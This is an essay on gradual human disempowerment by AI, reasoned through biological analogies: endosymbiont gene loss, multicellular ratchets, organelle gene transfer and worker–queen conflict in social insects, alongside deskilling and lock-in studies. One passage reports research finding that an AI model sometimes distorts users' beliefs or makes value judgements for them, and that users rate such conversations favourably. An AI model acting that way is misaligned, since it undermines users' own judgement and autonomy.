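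In both of the insects with these tiny *Vidania* genomes, other bacteria have nearly complete sets of genes for making amino acids. That fits the logic of the Black Queen hypothesis, since *Vidania* could lose genes whose work another microbe was doing. The losses seem to have been permanent. Michalik and colleagues found no case in which *Vidania* or its fellow endosymbiont *Sulcia* had gained a gene. Free-living bacteria can replace lost genes by taking up DNA from others, but Delmotte and colleagues report that endosymbionts like these have lost that ability too. (Mitochondria differ in that many of their genes moved to the host's nucleus.)

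### An amoeba that came to need its infection

In the 1960s, bacteria infected a laboratory strain of *Amoeba proteus* that the biologist Kwang Jeon was studying. The infection was harmful at first, but some amoebae survived with the bacteria living inside them. Within a few years, their descendants could not live without the bacteria.

Lorch and Jeon (1980), in *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, tested this dependence by keeping infected amoebae at 26.5°C, which rid them of the bacteria. The amoebae could no longer survive. Injecting bacteria back into them rescued them at first, but after they had gone long enough without bacteria, the damage was irreversible. Nuclei from the deprived amoebae still worked when transplanted into normal cells, but a new nucleus could not save a deprived cell, so the bacteria had apparently become necessary to the rest of the cell.

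It is less clear what the bacteria supply. Choi, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *Evidence for Simbiont-induced Alteration of a Host's Gene Expression*, found that infected amoebae had stopped using a gene for an enzyme that cells need for many chemical reactions. This loss could explain why the amoebae depend on the bacteria, but infected amoebae still had about half the normal activity of the enzyme. Jeon and Jeon (2004), in *Gene switching in Amoeba proteus caused by endosymbiotic bacteria*, reported that infection changes which of the amoeba's own genes for the enzyme are active. The amoeba may therefore have a substitute gene, in which case it depends on the bacteria for some other reason.

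Size, numbers and order of arrival are poor guides to which partner will become dependent. The amoeba was there before the bacteria, is far larger and contains them, yet it came to depend on them. Aphids and their bacteria depend on each other, and in the ocean the most numerous organisms depend on rarer ones. AI systems now need people to build chips, run power stations and repair equipment, but people could still come to need AI too.

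### Whether components become simpler

If components lose whatever the collective supplies, they should have fewer parts than organisms that live alone. The biologist Daniel McShea tested this in *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity* (2002) by counting the kinds of parts, such as organelles, in free-living single-celled organisms and in the cells of animals and land plants. The cells from multicellular bodies had significantly fewer kinds. McShea suggested that the reason is economy, since a cell no longer needs its own equipment for feeding and defense once the body as a whole handles both.

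The count covers only structures that biologists can see and tell apart, so it would miss differences in chemistry or in how cells respond to signals. It also doesn't measure the complexity of the whole body, which may have hundreds of cell types.

In *Individual versus social complexity, with particular reference to ant colonies* (2001), Carl Anderson and McShea had similarly argued that ant workers in larger and more elaborate societies tend to be individually simpler, with a narrower range of abilities. Their article reviews examples and makes predictions, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of cells.

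*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) suggests another reason for simplification. Simple components may be less useful to a collective than clever ones, but they are easier to control and less likely to find ways of benefiting at its expense. This is plausible, but it predicts much the same pattern as economy does, and the paper offers no test that would separate the two. Good evidence for it would be a component that had lost abilities that took almost no resources to keep but made it harder to control.

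Some researchers treat human culture as an exception to the loss of abilities in evolutionary transitions, because language and institutions can coordinate people without making them simpler. Others have wondered whether people are an exception. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* and concluded that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. Drawing on studies of ants, they proposed that people who share knowledge and make decisions in groups can manage with smaller brains, which use less energy.

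Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and concluded that brain size had not changed in 30,000 years. More than half of the skulls came from the past 100 years. Only 23 came from the period that mattered most for the claimed decline, and they were from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, where complex societies arose at different times. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk since the last ice age, but that the timing and cause are still open questions.

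The rebuttal is convincing about the date, and without a reliable date we have little reason to link any shrinkage to complex societies. In any case, a genetic change of this kind would take many generations, so if AI reduces what people can do within the next few decades, it will do so by changing what they learn and practise.

### What happens to human skills when people use AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from a 2025 study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so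 in 22.4% of 648 patients. All 19 doctors were experienced, so they had already learned the skill before AI was introduced.

However, something else may have changed at the same time. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before the centres had AI. If AI helps at all, this suggests that conditions or patients had become less favourable. Doctors' skills may well have declined, but we cannot tell from the study by how much.

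Randomised trials deal with this problem better, and most of them involve people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students who practised without AI, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints and held back the answers did 127% better in practice than those without AI, and about the same on the exam.

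Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar loss among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 people to complete a task with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI did not finish the task significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

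*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu et al., October 2026), a randomised trial with 30 instructors at a US university, found that a tool built for teaching can also do harm. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Final grades usually combine several kinds of work, so they measure unaided skill less directly than the Turkish exam did.

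Other trials have found that AI improves learning. Greg Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time. They tested the students soon afterwards, so the study provides little evidence about how long the gains last. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Benjamin Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters with or without AI. Those who practised with AI put in less effort but then wrote better letters without help, including a day later.

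Differences in how the tools are designed and used seem to explain part of this disagreement. People tend to learn less when the AI does the part of the task they would have learned from.

People can also hand over judgements that nobody would normally test. *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examined about 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, but they became more frequent over the period studied. Users also tended to rate conversations showing these signs more favourably than others.

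The study used software to classify transcripts and did not follow the users, so it measured a risk of disempowerment rather than a loss of ability. The favourable ratings are still a concern because a company that trains its models to please users could unintentionally make such conversations more common.

### Whether people can regain what they lose

A person who has stopped doing mental arithmetic can recover the skill with practice, whereas *Vidania* cannot recover the genes it lost for making six amino acids. This important difference applies mainly to people who once had the skill or can find a teacher. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older and most knowledgeable Inuit in north-western Greenland. The survivors did not know how to make kayaks or bows, and their descendants did without them for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them to make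 both.

The Greenlanders recovered their lost skills because another population had kept them, much as a free-living bacterium can pick up a lost gene from a neighbour. If people everywhere gave up the same skill, no other population could teach it to them. They might still have written instructions, recordings and AI teachers, which make a complete loss less likely than it was in Greenland. But documents often leave out what practitioners learn by doing, and AI teachers would be of little use if people needed the skill because AI had failed or because they no longer trusted it.

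Institutions may find it harder than individuals to recover lost skills, because rebuilding a skilled department costs money long before it produces results. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments relying on AI could lose so much expertise that they cannot feasibly rebuild it. The argument is weak evidence because it rests on a simulation that assumes such a point of no return.

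Under the test for counterparts, the loss of unused abilities is a close match. In both bacteria and people, an outside supply removes the benefit of keeping an ability that takes resources to maintain, and losing the ability reduces functional autonomy. A student who skips practice saves effort and a firm that stops training juniors saves money, just as a bacterium saves iron. People can also lose a skill by forgetting it, without saving anything, which is roughly comparable to genetic drift. The match is in how the process works, and the trials do not show that it has gone far in people.

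In one respect, reliance on AI is less self-limiting than the Black Queen process. In the ocean, the supply shrinks as more species stop contributing to it, so some species always do better by keeping the ability. An AI service does not become scarcer when fewer people can do its work, so people would keep a skill only if they enjoyed it, distrusted the service or had some other reason to train. Unreliable AI may give them a reason, just as losing an ability harmed the bacteria that Ramesh and colleagues studied because their neighbours supplied too little to make up for it. That reason will weaken as AI improves.

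Dependence on technology is also much older than AI. *Becoming human in the age of AI* (Högberg, 2026) describes people as obligatory tool users whose ancestors have relied on tools for about three million years. With most of those tools, people still decided what to do with them. An accountant who can no longer add up a column by hand has lost little control while a calculator is available. But an official who can no longer tell whether an AI system's advice is sound cannot overrule it for good reasons, even if the official still has the legal authority to do so.

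## Losing independent reproduction, and why it is rarely regained

A *Prochlorococcus* cell depends on its neighbours for protection, but it can still divide and found a new population wherever such neighbours live. A muscle cell, an ant worker and a mitochondrion cannot found a new population outside the collective. Body cells lost this reproductive autonomy through a switch in their development, workers through the way they grow up, and mitochondria partly because many of their genes moved to the nucleus. Some of these losses are much easier to undo than others.

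### Body cells and workers

In the alga *Volvox carteri*, the gene *regA* turns small cells into body cells, which never divide again. An adult has 1,000 to 2,000 body cells and up to 16 large reproductive cells.

A single mutation can undo the body cells' sterility. Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod (2023), in *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity*, describe mutants with a faulty *regA* gene, whose body cells develop normally at first and then turn into reproductive cells. Selection among colonies presumably keeps the gene working, because a colony whose body cells all became reproductive would stop swimming.

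Grochau-Wright and colleagues think that *regA* evolved from a gene that single-celled ancestors used to postpone reproduction under stress, which helped them survive until conditions improved. In *Volvox*, cell size triggers the response instead of stress, and the delay has become permanent. How *regA* stops reproduction is less clear. The genes for photosynthesis are highly active in body cells, at about half their level in reproductive cells, which counts against the long-held view that *regA* starves the cell by shutting down photosynthesis.

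Insect workers commit to their role later in development than *Volvox* cells do, but in many species they still commit before adulthood. An ant or honeybee larva that develops into a worker emerges with a worker's body and cannot mate, whatever happens to the colony afterwards. According to Bourke, Boomsma considers this commitment equivalent to a cell becoming part of the body, or to an organelle becoming enclosed in a host and reproducing only with it.

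The equivalence is imperfect because many ant, bee and wasp workers can still have sons. But they cannot found a colony, which requires daughters. Workers of some ants, including fire ants, have no ovaries and so cannot reproduce at all.

### How organelle genes moved to the nucleus

Chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae, also descend from bacteria that settled inside other cells. Like the endosymbionts of insects, chloroplasts and mitochondria lost many genes through disuse. They also lost genes that the cell still needs, because copies of those genes had moved to the nucleus. The cell now makes those proteins outside the organelle and imports them. Human mitochondria still make 13 of their proteins, and *Mitonuclear Interactions in the Maintenance of Mitochondrial Integrity* describes at least five pathways that import the rest. The imported proteins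 include the enzymes that copy mitochondrial DNA, so a mitochondrion cannot copy its genome without the nucleus.

In one yeast experiment, researchers measured how often DNA moves from the mitochondria to the nucleus. They placed a small ring of DNA inside the mitochondria. The ring carried a gene that works only in the nucleus, so if a cell gained the gene's function, the DNA had moved there. This happened about once per 50,000 cells per generation. DNA moved in the opposite direction at least 100,000 times less often. The first rate overstates how often genes move permanently, because the ring did not become part of a chromosome.

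To measure how often chloroplast DNA moves permanently into the nucleus, researchers gave tobacco chloroplasts an antibiotic resistance gene that works only in the nucleus, then looked for resistant seedlings and leaf cells. *Nuclear Integrants of Organellar DNA Contribute to Genome Structure and Evolution* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) reports one transfer in about 16,000 pollen grains and one in 5 million body cells. Another experiment found one in 11,000 pollen grains but only one in 273,000 ovules. The rate may be higher in pollen because chloroplasts often break down there and release their DNA.

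These rates depend partly on how well a cell repairs its chromosomes. Stray DNA can insert itself where a chromosome has broken, so slow repair gives it more opportunities. *Suppression of plastid-to-nucleus gene transfer by DNA double-strand break repair* (Gonzalez-Duran, Kroop and colleagues, 2025) found that disabling either of two repair pathways in tobacco led to 5 to 20 times as many transfers in pollen. It also found that transfers in leaf tissue accumulated at a steady rate during the experiment, so the earlier figure for body cells depends on how long those researchers waited before counting.

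Most gene transfers from an organelle to the nucleus have no lasting effect. The transferred gene usually needs new control sequences before it works, and its protein needs a signal directing it back to the organelle. Many insertions also disappear; in rice, about 80% of the chloroplast DNA that enters the nucleus is gone within a million years. But once a single transfer produces a working nuclear copy, the organelle can lose its own copy without harm, and the gene then has almost no chance of returning.

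Genes move mainly from organelles to the nucleus because a cell has many organelles but usually only one nucleus. If a mitochondrion bursts, its DNA spills out and the cell survives, whereas a cell whose nucleus bursts will probably die. Moving a gene to the nucleus can also save energy, because a cell maintains many copies of the organelle's genome (Kelly 2021, *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*). For most of the genes that moved, this saves more energy than importing the protein into the organelle uses. Genes in the nucleus also mix through sexual reproduction, which helps selection remove harmful mutations.

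Both advantages have limits, since some genes have stayed in the organelles. According to *Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, the genes that mitochondria kept tend to be the ones most active in a related free-living bacterium. Importing very large amounts of a protein may use more energy than moving its gene would save. Genes may also have stayed because their proteins repel water, which makes them hard to import. *Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane* argues that genes stayed because the organelle has to adjust production of their proteins on the spot.

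Such genes can be moved. *Transfer of chloroplast rbcL and atpB genes to nucleus enables partial rescue* describes moving two genes that all 15 species in its comparison had kept in the chloroplast. Algae with one of the genes in the nucleus made about 10% of the normal amount of that gene's protein and recovered much of their growth. Algae with the other made less than 6% and could not live by photosynthesis in ordinary air. Such a partly successful move would soon disappear in nature, so the present division of genes may be stable without being the only workable one.

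### Bacterial groups that evolved a life cycle

Researchers have watched bacterial groups begin to reproduce as groups. When *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in still broth, some mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface. Cells that make no glue, known as cheats, then spread through the mat until it collapses.

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, used cheats to reproduce the mats. Each mat grew from a single type of glue-making cell. To reproduce, it had to stay intact for six days and produce some cheats, which the researchers moved to fresh broth. The cheats then had three days to produce glue-makers again, and the most common type of glue-maker founded the next mat.

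A lineage therefore needed suitable mutations twice in every cycle. In a preliminary experiment, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth cycle. For the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving line from the same population, so lines that completed the cycle reliably could spread. Every population still had living lines after ten cycles. The evolved lines left more new mats than their ancestors did, but each mat contained fewer cells.

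The evolved lines did better because they switched more reliably between the two cell types, not because their cells grew faster. In the most successful line, a mutation in a gene called *mutS* made copying errors more common. Some of these errors fell in a run of seven identical DNA letters in a gene that controls glue production. Adding a letter turned the gene off, and removing one turned it back on. Lines that had depended on rare mutations to switch now had something like a simple programme of development. This switch arose in one line and spread to all eight in its population.

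In a control experiment, glue-makers founded the new mats directly and the researchers discarded the cheats. Those groups did not evolve the same combination of more successful mats and fewer cells. Reproducing through a different type of cell therefore seems to have mattered, not just competition among groups or founding each group from a single type.

### Whether fitness can move from cells to groups

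Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the groups' fitness had become "decoupled" from their cells' fitness. This fits a theory in which fitness, or reproductive success, passes from the components to the collective during a transition. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* that fitness cannot pass from one to the other. Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose and Paul Rainey worked on both papers, so they were partly correcting their own interpretation.

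The objection is that the experiment measured the two kinds of fitness over different periods. It counted new mats over a whole cycle, but cells only within a mat at the end of the first six days. Suppose mats of lineage A each contain 1,000 cells and leave 1.5 new mats per cycle, while mats of lineage B each contain 800 cells and leave two. Within a mat, B's cells seem less successful. But if each lineage begins with one mat, after ten cycles A has about 58 mats and 58,000 cells, while B has 1,024 mats and 819,000 cells. Within each lineage, the number of cells has grown by the same factor as the number of mats.

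Bourrat and colleagues prove that this equality holds whenever the mix of group sizes in a population becomes stable. The exception is groups that can grow or shrink without limit, which real organisms cannot do.

How well a cell would do alone can decline during a transition. In snowflake yeast, for example, long cells pack together better in a cluster, while round cells do better alone. As the clusters evolve longer cells, the cells become worse at living alone, but the ability they lose does not pass to the cluster. Selection acts on the cells only in the setting where they live, and in a cluster it favours long cells. Clusters would still evolve long cells even if those cells also did well alone.

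Bourrat and colleagues suggest a different sign of a transition, which is that the group escapes a trade-off that constrained single cells. For instance, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme that cyanobacteria use to capture nitrogen from the air, so one cell cannot do both at the same time. Some cyanobacteria that grow in filaments get around this by having certain cells, which can no longer divide, capture nitrogen for the rest.

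Neither side disputes the measurements, so the disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what a loss of reproductive autonomy means. A cell lineage in a successful group may have more descendants than ever even though it can no longer reproduce outside the group. Similarly, people could become richer in an economy run by AI while becoming less able to support themselves outside it.

### Ratchets that keep components in a group

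In *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Libby and Ratcliff proposed that cells can become stuck in groups by evolving traits that help them there but would harm them alone. They give the example of programmed cell death, which kills a single-celled organism but can remove damaged cells from a body. Doing poorly alone does a cell no harm while its group is thriving, but it matters if conditions change and cells would otherwise do better by leaving.

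New groups may need some protection of this kind because living in a group often lowers fitness. Clustered yeast is about 10% less fit than single cells when there is no selection for sinking quickly. Mat-forming *Pseudomonas* is about 20% less fit than its ancestor when cells don't need to reach the surface.

Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, modelled cells in an environment that sometimes favours groups and sometimes single cells. Each type begins with a fitness of 1 in the environment that suits it and 0.9 in the other. A mutation that raises a grouped cell's fitness by 0.03 when groups are favoured raises it by a fifth as much, 0.006, when they are not. If the mutation acts as a ratchet, a cell that leaves the group loses 0.03 in fitness.

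If grouped cells acquire three such mutations, their fitness in the environment that favours single cells rises from 0.9 to 0.918. Without a ratchet, a cell that left the group would still have a fitness of 1, so single cells would take over. With the ratchet, its fitness would be only 0.91, so leaving would no longer be an advantage even in this environment.

Mutations can also make cells leave groups less often. In the model, cells that spent a long time in an environment favouring groups evolved to switch back to single life about once in 1,000 reproductions, down from once in 10. The two effects can reinforce each other. If the environment changes every ten generations and each type has an advantage of 0.1 in its own environment, the fastest-growing lineages switch about 20% of the time. If ratcheting reduces the single cells' advantage to 0.07, the fastest-growing lineages switch less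 than one time in a million.

The ratchet had no visible effect when the initial disadvantage was 0.5 instead of 0.1, because the simulated populations acquired too few mutations. Libby and colleagues also left out the physical structure of groups, and they note that nobody knows how common ratcheting mutations are in nature. A ratchet would harm slime moulds that have to return to living as single cells to feed.

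A component can become inseparable from a larger structure even if joining it brought no benefit. The Max Planck Society's *Molecular time travel* (2020) describes work by Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and colleagues on steroid hormone receptors, proteins that function in pairs. The researchers reconstructed ancient versions and found that they worked equally well with or without a partner, yet the pairing has lasted for 450 million years.

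The explanation is that water does not reach the surfaces where the two proteins meet, so mutations that make those surfaces oily do no harm. Such mutations arise often, so they build up wherever a partner covers the surface. If the proteins then separated, the oily patches would touch water, and the proteins would become unstable and clump together. Selection therefore preserves the pairing.

Hochberg and colleagues found signs of the same process in most of the hundreds of protein families they examined. *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* also concludes that in many complexes of identical proteins, joining probably adds no biochemical function. A long-lasting dependence is therefore poor evidence that the partnership was ever useful. The paper found that the parts of a contact surface tend to evolve together, though, so both selection and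 the ratchet shape these surfaces.

### Bees, yeast and cancers that regained independence

Some components have regained their reproductive autonomy. Among insects, the clearest cases are sweat bees, which have evolved colonies and returned to solitary nesting several times (Beryl Jones, Benjamin Rubin and colleagues, *Convergent and complementary selection shaped gains and losses of eusociality in sweat bees*, 2023). One species, *Halictus rubicundus*, can switch between the two without evolving. It forms colonies where summers are long enough to raise workers before reproductive offspring, and nests alone where they are short. When Jeremy Field and colleagues moved bees from a cool northern site to southern England, some of the nests there included workers (*Cryptic Plasticity Underlies a Major Evolutionary Transition*, 2010).

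In these bees, workers have much the same bodies as queens and many can mate, so a female still has what she needs to nest alone. Biologists know of no return to solitary life in ants or honeybees, whose workers grow up physically different from queens. Some parasitic ants have lost their workers, but their queens rely on workers of other species.

Laboratory yeast can also return to single-celled life. In *Adaptation, Chance, and History in Experimental Evolution Reversals to Unicellularity* (2019), María Rebolleda-Gómez and Michael Travisano selected strongly against clusters in yeast that had recently evolved them. Single cells returned quickly in every population, and adding some selection in favour of clusters slowed this only slightly. If a ratchet had begun to operate, it was still weak. *Pseudomonas* mats also revert easily, since one mutation can be enough to stop a cell making glue.

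Transmissible cancers are a stranger case, because body cells gain descendants that can outlive the body, but without returning to their ancestors' way of life. Besides the Tasmanian devil cancer, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* lists examples in dogs and marine bivalves. The dog cancer is thousands of years old and spreads mainly during mating. *Multicellularity in animals* notes that these cancers have evolved ways to avoid their hosts' defences. But they remain parasites. Andrea Strakova and colleagues reported in 2016 that the dog cancer had taken new mitochondria from its hosts at least five times.

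A lineage of honeybee workers also reproduces without a queen of its own. In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape honeybees into northern South Africa. Cape workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, and the descendants of a single worker have spread through colonies of a neighbouring subspecies ever since. These workers lay eggs but do little work, and the colonies they invade eventually die.

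Apart from these parasites, components have regained independence where they still had nearly everything they needed to live alone. A return is much less likely after a component has lost the necessary genes or body parts, and biologists have never found a free-living descendant of a mitochondrion. But too few cases have evolved separately to say exactly when a return becomes impossible.

### What organisations can do without AI

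People do not need AI to have children, so human disempowerment has no literal counterpart to the loss of reproductive autonomy. But institutions also have to renew themselves. Households bring up children, firms and states train successors, and people found new organisations. If people could no longer do these things without AI, they would have lost something comparable to reproductive autonomy.

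A ratchet would leave an organisation that loses AI worse off than it was before adopting it. The Polish colonoscopy figures have this pattern, although AI may not be the cause. A fall in output after losing AI is not enough to show a ratchet, because the organisation may only have lost what AI had added.

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data-protection authority had ChatGPT taken offline there for about four weeks, which provided a rough test of whether programmers depended on it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Many Italians found ways around the block, so the recovery does not prove that programmers managed without AI. ChatGPT was also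 only four months old, so they had had little time to become dependent on it.

Failures of ordinary software show that longer reliance can leave an organization unable to work without it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its software for matching crews to planes could not catch up. Airlines once did this work by hand, but they had far fewer flights and staff trained to do it. The disruption was severe but short, and Delta recovered by repairing the software rather than returning to manual scheduling.

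The evidence on successors is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to study jobs in which AI can do much of the work. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers had held up. Employers that hire fewer beginners now may later have fewer experienced staff. But the study could not rule out every other cause of the fall, and firms can start hiring beginners again if they need them.

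Institutions were failing to train successors long before AI. In April 2020, New Jersey's old computers could not handle the number of people claiming unemployment benefits. The state still depended on those computers but no longer had enough people who understood them, so the governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

Little evidence suggests that founding an organisation requires AI. Nearly all existing firms and every state began without it. A new software company that refused to use AI might fail today, but the cause would be competition from companies that used it, much as a lone cell does badly in an environment that favours groups. A local bakery would be at much less of a disadvantage.

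Removing a technology can be slow even when a replacement exists. In 2020 the US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help smaller telecommunications companies replace equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The full cost came to nearly $5 billion, and Congress did not approve the rest until December 2024.

A similar argument has begun over Chinese open-weight AI models, which anyone can download. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) that the Republican chairs of two House committees want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. American companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor use them. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years.

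The chairs wanted early action, so they had a reason to stress how hard removal would be. They also recommended developing American open models. A company that replaced a Chinese model with an American one would still rely on AI as much as before. AI could make such changes easier by rewriting the software built around a particular model. Companies might then depend less on any one supplier but more on AI in general.

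### Which ratchets resemble institutional lock-in

Lock-in to AI most resembles the ratchet in which cells acquire traits that help them in a group but harm them when alone. A firm with reliable AI can save money by closing its training scheme, dropping its manual procedures and redesigning jobs around the software. Each change is profitable while the AI works, but leaves the firm less able to manage without it. No supplier has to plan this, and competition may favour the firms that take these changes furthest.

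Cells and firms are a partial match under the test for counterparts. Both adapt to one setting in ways that make them do worse in another. But the cell's lineage can no longer reproduce successfully alone, whereas the firm loses functional autonomy and its staff can still leave and start another. People may also lose some control over a system they depend on, because a threat to switch it off is less credible if doing so would stop their own work.

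Cells return to single life through chance mutations, and selection can make those mutations less frequent. This is a poorer match for human reliance on AI, because managers can decide to stop using it. Long contracts and missing records make stopping more expensive, but they do not prevent anyone from considering it.

The protein ratchet fits one part of lock-in, the gradual build-up of unintended dependencies. For example, one program may come to rely on a quirk in another's output, and people may notice only when they try to remove the second program. But proteins can stay paired for hundreds of millions of years without any benefit because the pairing does the organism almost no harm. A firm pays for its AI every month, so it has a reason to drop a system that does nothing useful. The ratchet therefore helps explain why AI is difficult to remove, but not why firms keep using it.

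The movement of genes from organelles to the nucleus has no counterpart in people's dependence on AI. Genes rarely return because organelles often burst and spill their DNA, while the nucleus seldom does. If a firm puts its employees' knowledge into an AI system and then stops teaching it to new staff, the loss looks similar, but nothing comparable stops the knowledge from returning to people. An AI system can write a manual or teach a course, so whether the knowledge returns depends on whether anyone pays for the training.

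Unlike natural selection, institutions can also prepare for a failure that has not happened yet. In the late 1990s the US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, because satellite navigation was easier and more accurate. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disable the satellites. The navy had help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. A navy can justify paying for a skill it may never need, but a firm that keeps people trained in every task it gives to AI will have higher costs than competitors that don't, until the AI fails.

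## The power that components keep by doing necessary work

A component that can no longer live or breed outside a collective can still affect what the collective does. An ant worker cannot found a colony, but she feeds her colony's young and can kill them. Mitochondria cannot survive outside a cell, yet in many plants their genes can stop the host from making pollen. Kulveit and colleagues think people have similar influence, because institutions need their work and so have a reason to treat them well.

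If that is right, AI that did the work would remove the reason. The biology helps show what influence that comes from doing necessary work depends on, and political history gives some idea of how much of people's influence comes from such work.

### Queens, workers and the sex of the young

In a colony whose queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is 0.75 to her sisters and 0.25 to her brothers. Trivers and Hare (1976), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, worked out how this should affect the way a colony divides food between raising new queens and raising males. Selection on the workers favours giving three times as much food to new queens as to males. At that ratio, males are so scarce that food given to them yields three times as many descendants as the same amount given to new queens, which cancels out the workers' closer relatedness to their sisters. The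 queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, at 0.5, so selection on her favours an equal split. The ratio in a real colony therefore measures whether the workers or the queen have more power.

Trivers and Hare found ratios close to 3 to 1 in ants with a single queen, but nearly equal spending in slave-making ants, which steal pupae from other species and rely on the captives to raise their young. The captives are unrelated to the brood and gain nothing by favouring one sex, so the queen's preference for equal spending prevails. But even captives have some power. In 2009 Alexandra Achenbach and Susanne Foitzik reported that the captives of one slave-making species kill many of the pupae in their care.

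Later figures are less favourable to workers. In their 1995 book *Social Evolution in Ants*, Andrew Bourke and Nigel Franks put the average share of reproductive investment going to females at about 63% across 40 single-queen species. That is between the 50% that selection on queens favours and the 75% that selection on workers favours.

Species differ in many ways besides relatedness, so comparing colonies of one species is a better test. Suppose a population devotes 2.5 times as many resources to raising females as to raising males, which makes each unit devoted to males 2.5 times as productive. For workers whose mother mated once, a unit devoted to females is worth 0.75 and a unit devoted to males is worth 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, so they do best by raising only females. If their mother mated twice, their average relatedness to sisters falls to 0.5, which is below 0.625, so they do best by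 raising only males. A queen is equally related to her young in both kinds of colony, so she gains nothing from this split.

Meunier, West and Chapuisat (2008), in *Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera*, noted that colonies had split in the predicted way in 19 of 25 species or populations. In the seven species with suitable data for measuring the strength of the effect, differences in workers' relatedness accounted for 20.9% of the variation among colonies. Workers therefore have some control, but most of the variation has other causes.

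Experiments also support the theory. In 1991, Ulrich Mueller removed the queens from colonies of one sweat bee species, and a daughter took over each one. The remaining workers were then raising nieces and nephews, to whom they were equally related. These colonies invested relatively less in females than colonies that kept their queen.

Workers can change the sex investment ratio by killing males or by raising more of the female larvae as queens. *Sex investment ratios in eusocial Hymenoptera support inclusive fitness theory* (Bourke, 2015) cites evidence of both in ants. Killing males wastes the food already fed to them, but models show that selection can favour it anyway.

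Edward Wilson and Martin Nowak offered an explanation that involves no conflict. New ant queens are much larger than males, so a colony that raised equal numbers of each, so that every male could mate, would put more resources into females. Bourke replies that selection does not favor getting every male a mate. If a female takes twice the resources of a male to raise, the stable outcome for a mother is two males for every female, even if half the males never mate. Wilson and Nowak's account also does not explain why sex ratios differ between colonies of the same species according to how closely related the workers are.

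### How queens limit the workers' control

Workers can only raise more females if the queen lays enough female eggs. Helms, Reuter and Keller (2005), in *Sex-Ratio Conflict Between Queens and Workers in Eusocial Hymenoptera*, simulated colonies in which the queen laid five times more eggs than the colony could raise into new queens and males. If a colony can raise 100 of these young and the queen lays 500 eggs, half of them female, the workers could raise 100 females. But if 90% of the eggs are male, there are only 50 females, and workers that killed all the males would raise only half as many young as the colony could support. Laying so many male eggs also harms the queen, because the colony needs female eggs to produce its workers.

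Some queens seem to have this power. Luc Passera and colleagues reported in 2001 that when they swapped queens between fire ant colonies specialising in males and those specialising in females, the sex ratios changed with the queens. Helms and colleagues found that their simulated colonies often split into male and female specialists even though workers' relatedness was the same in every colony. Such a split is therefore poor evidence of worker control unless it matches differences in relatedness.

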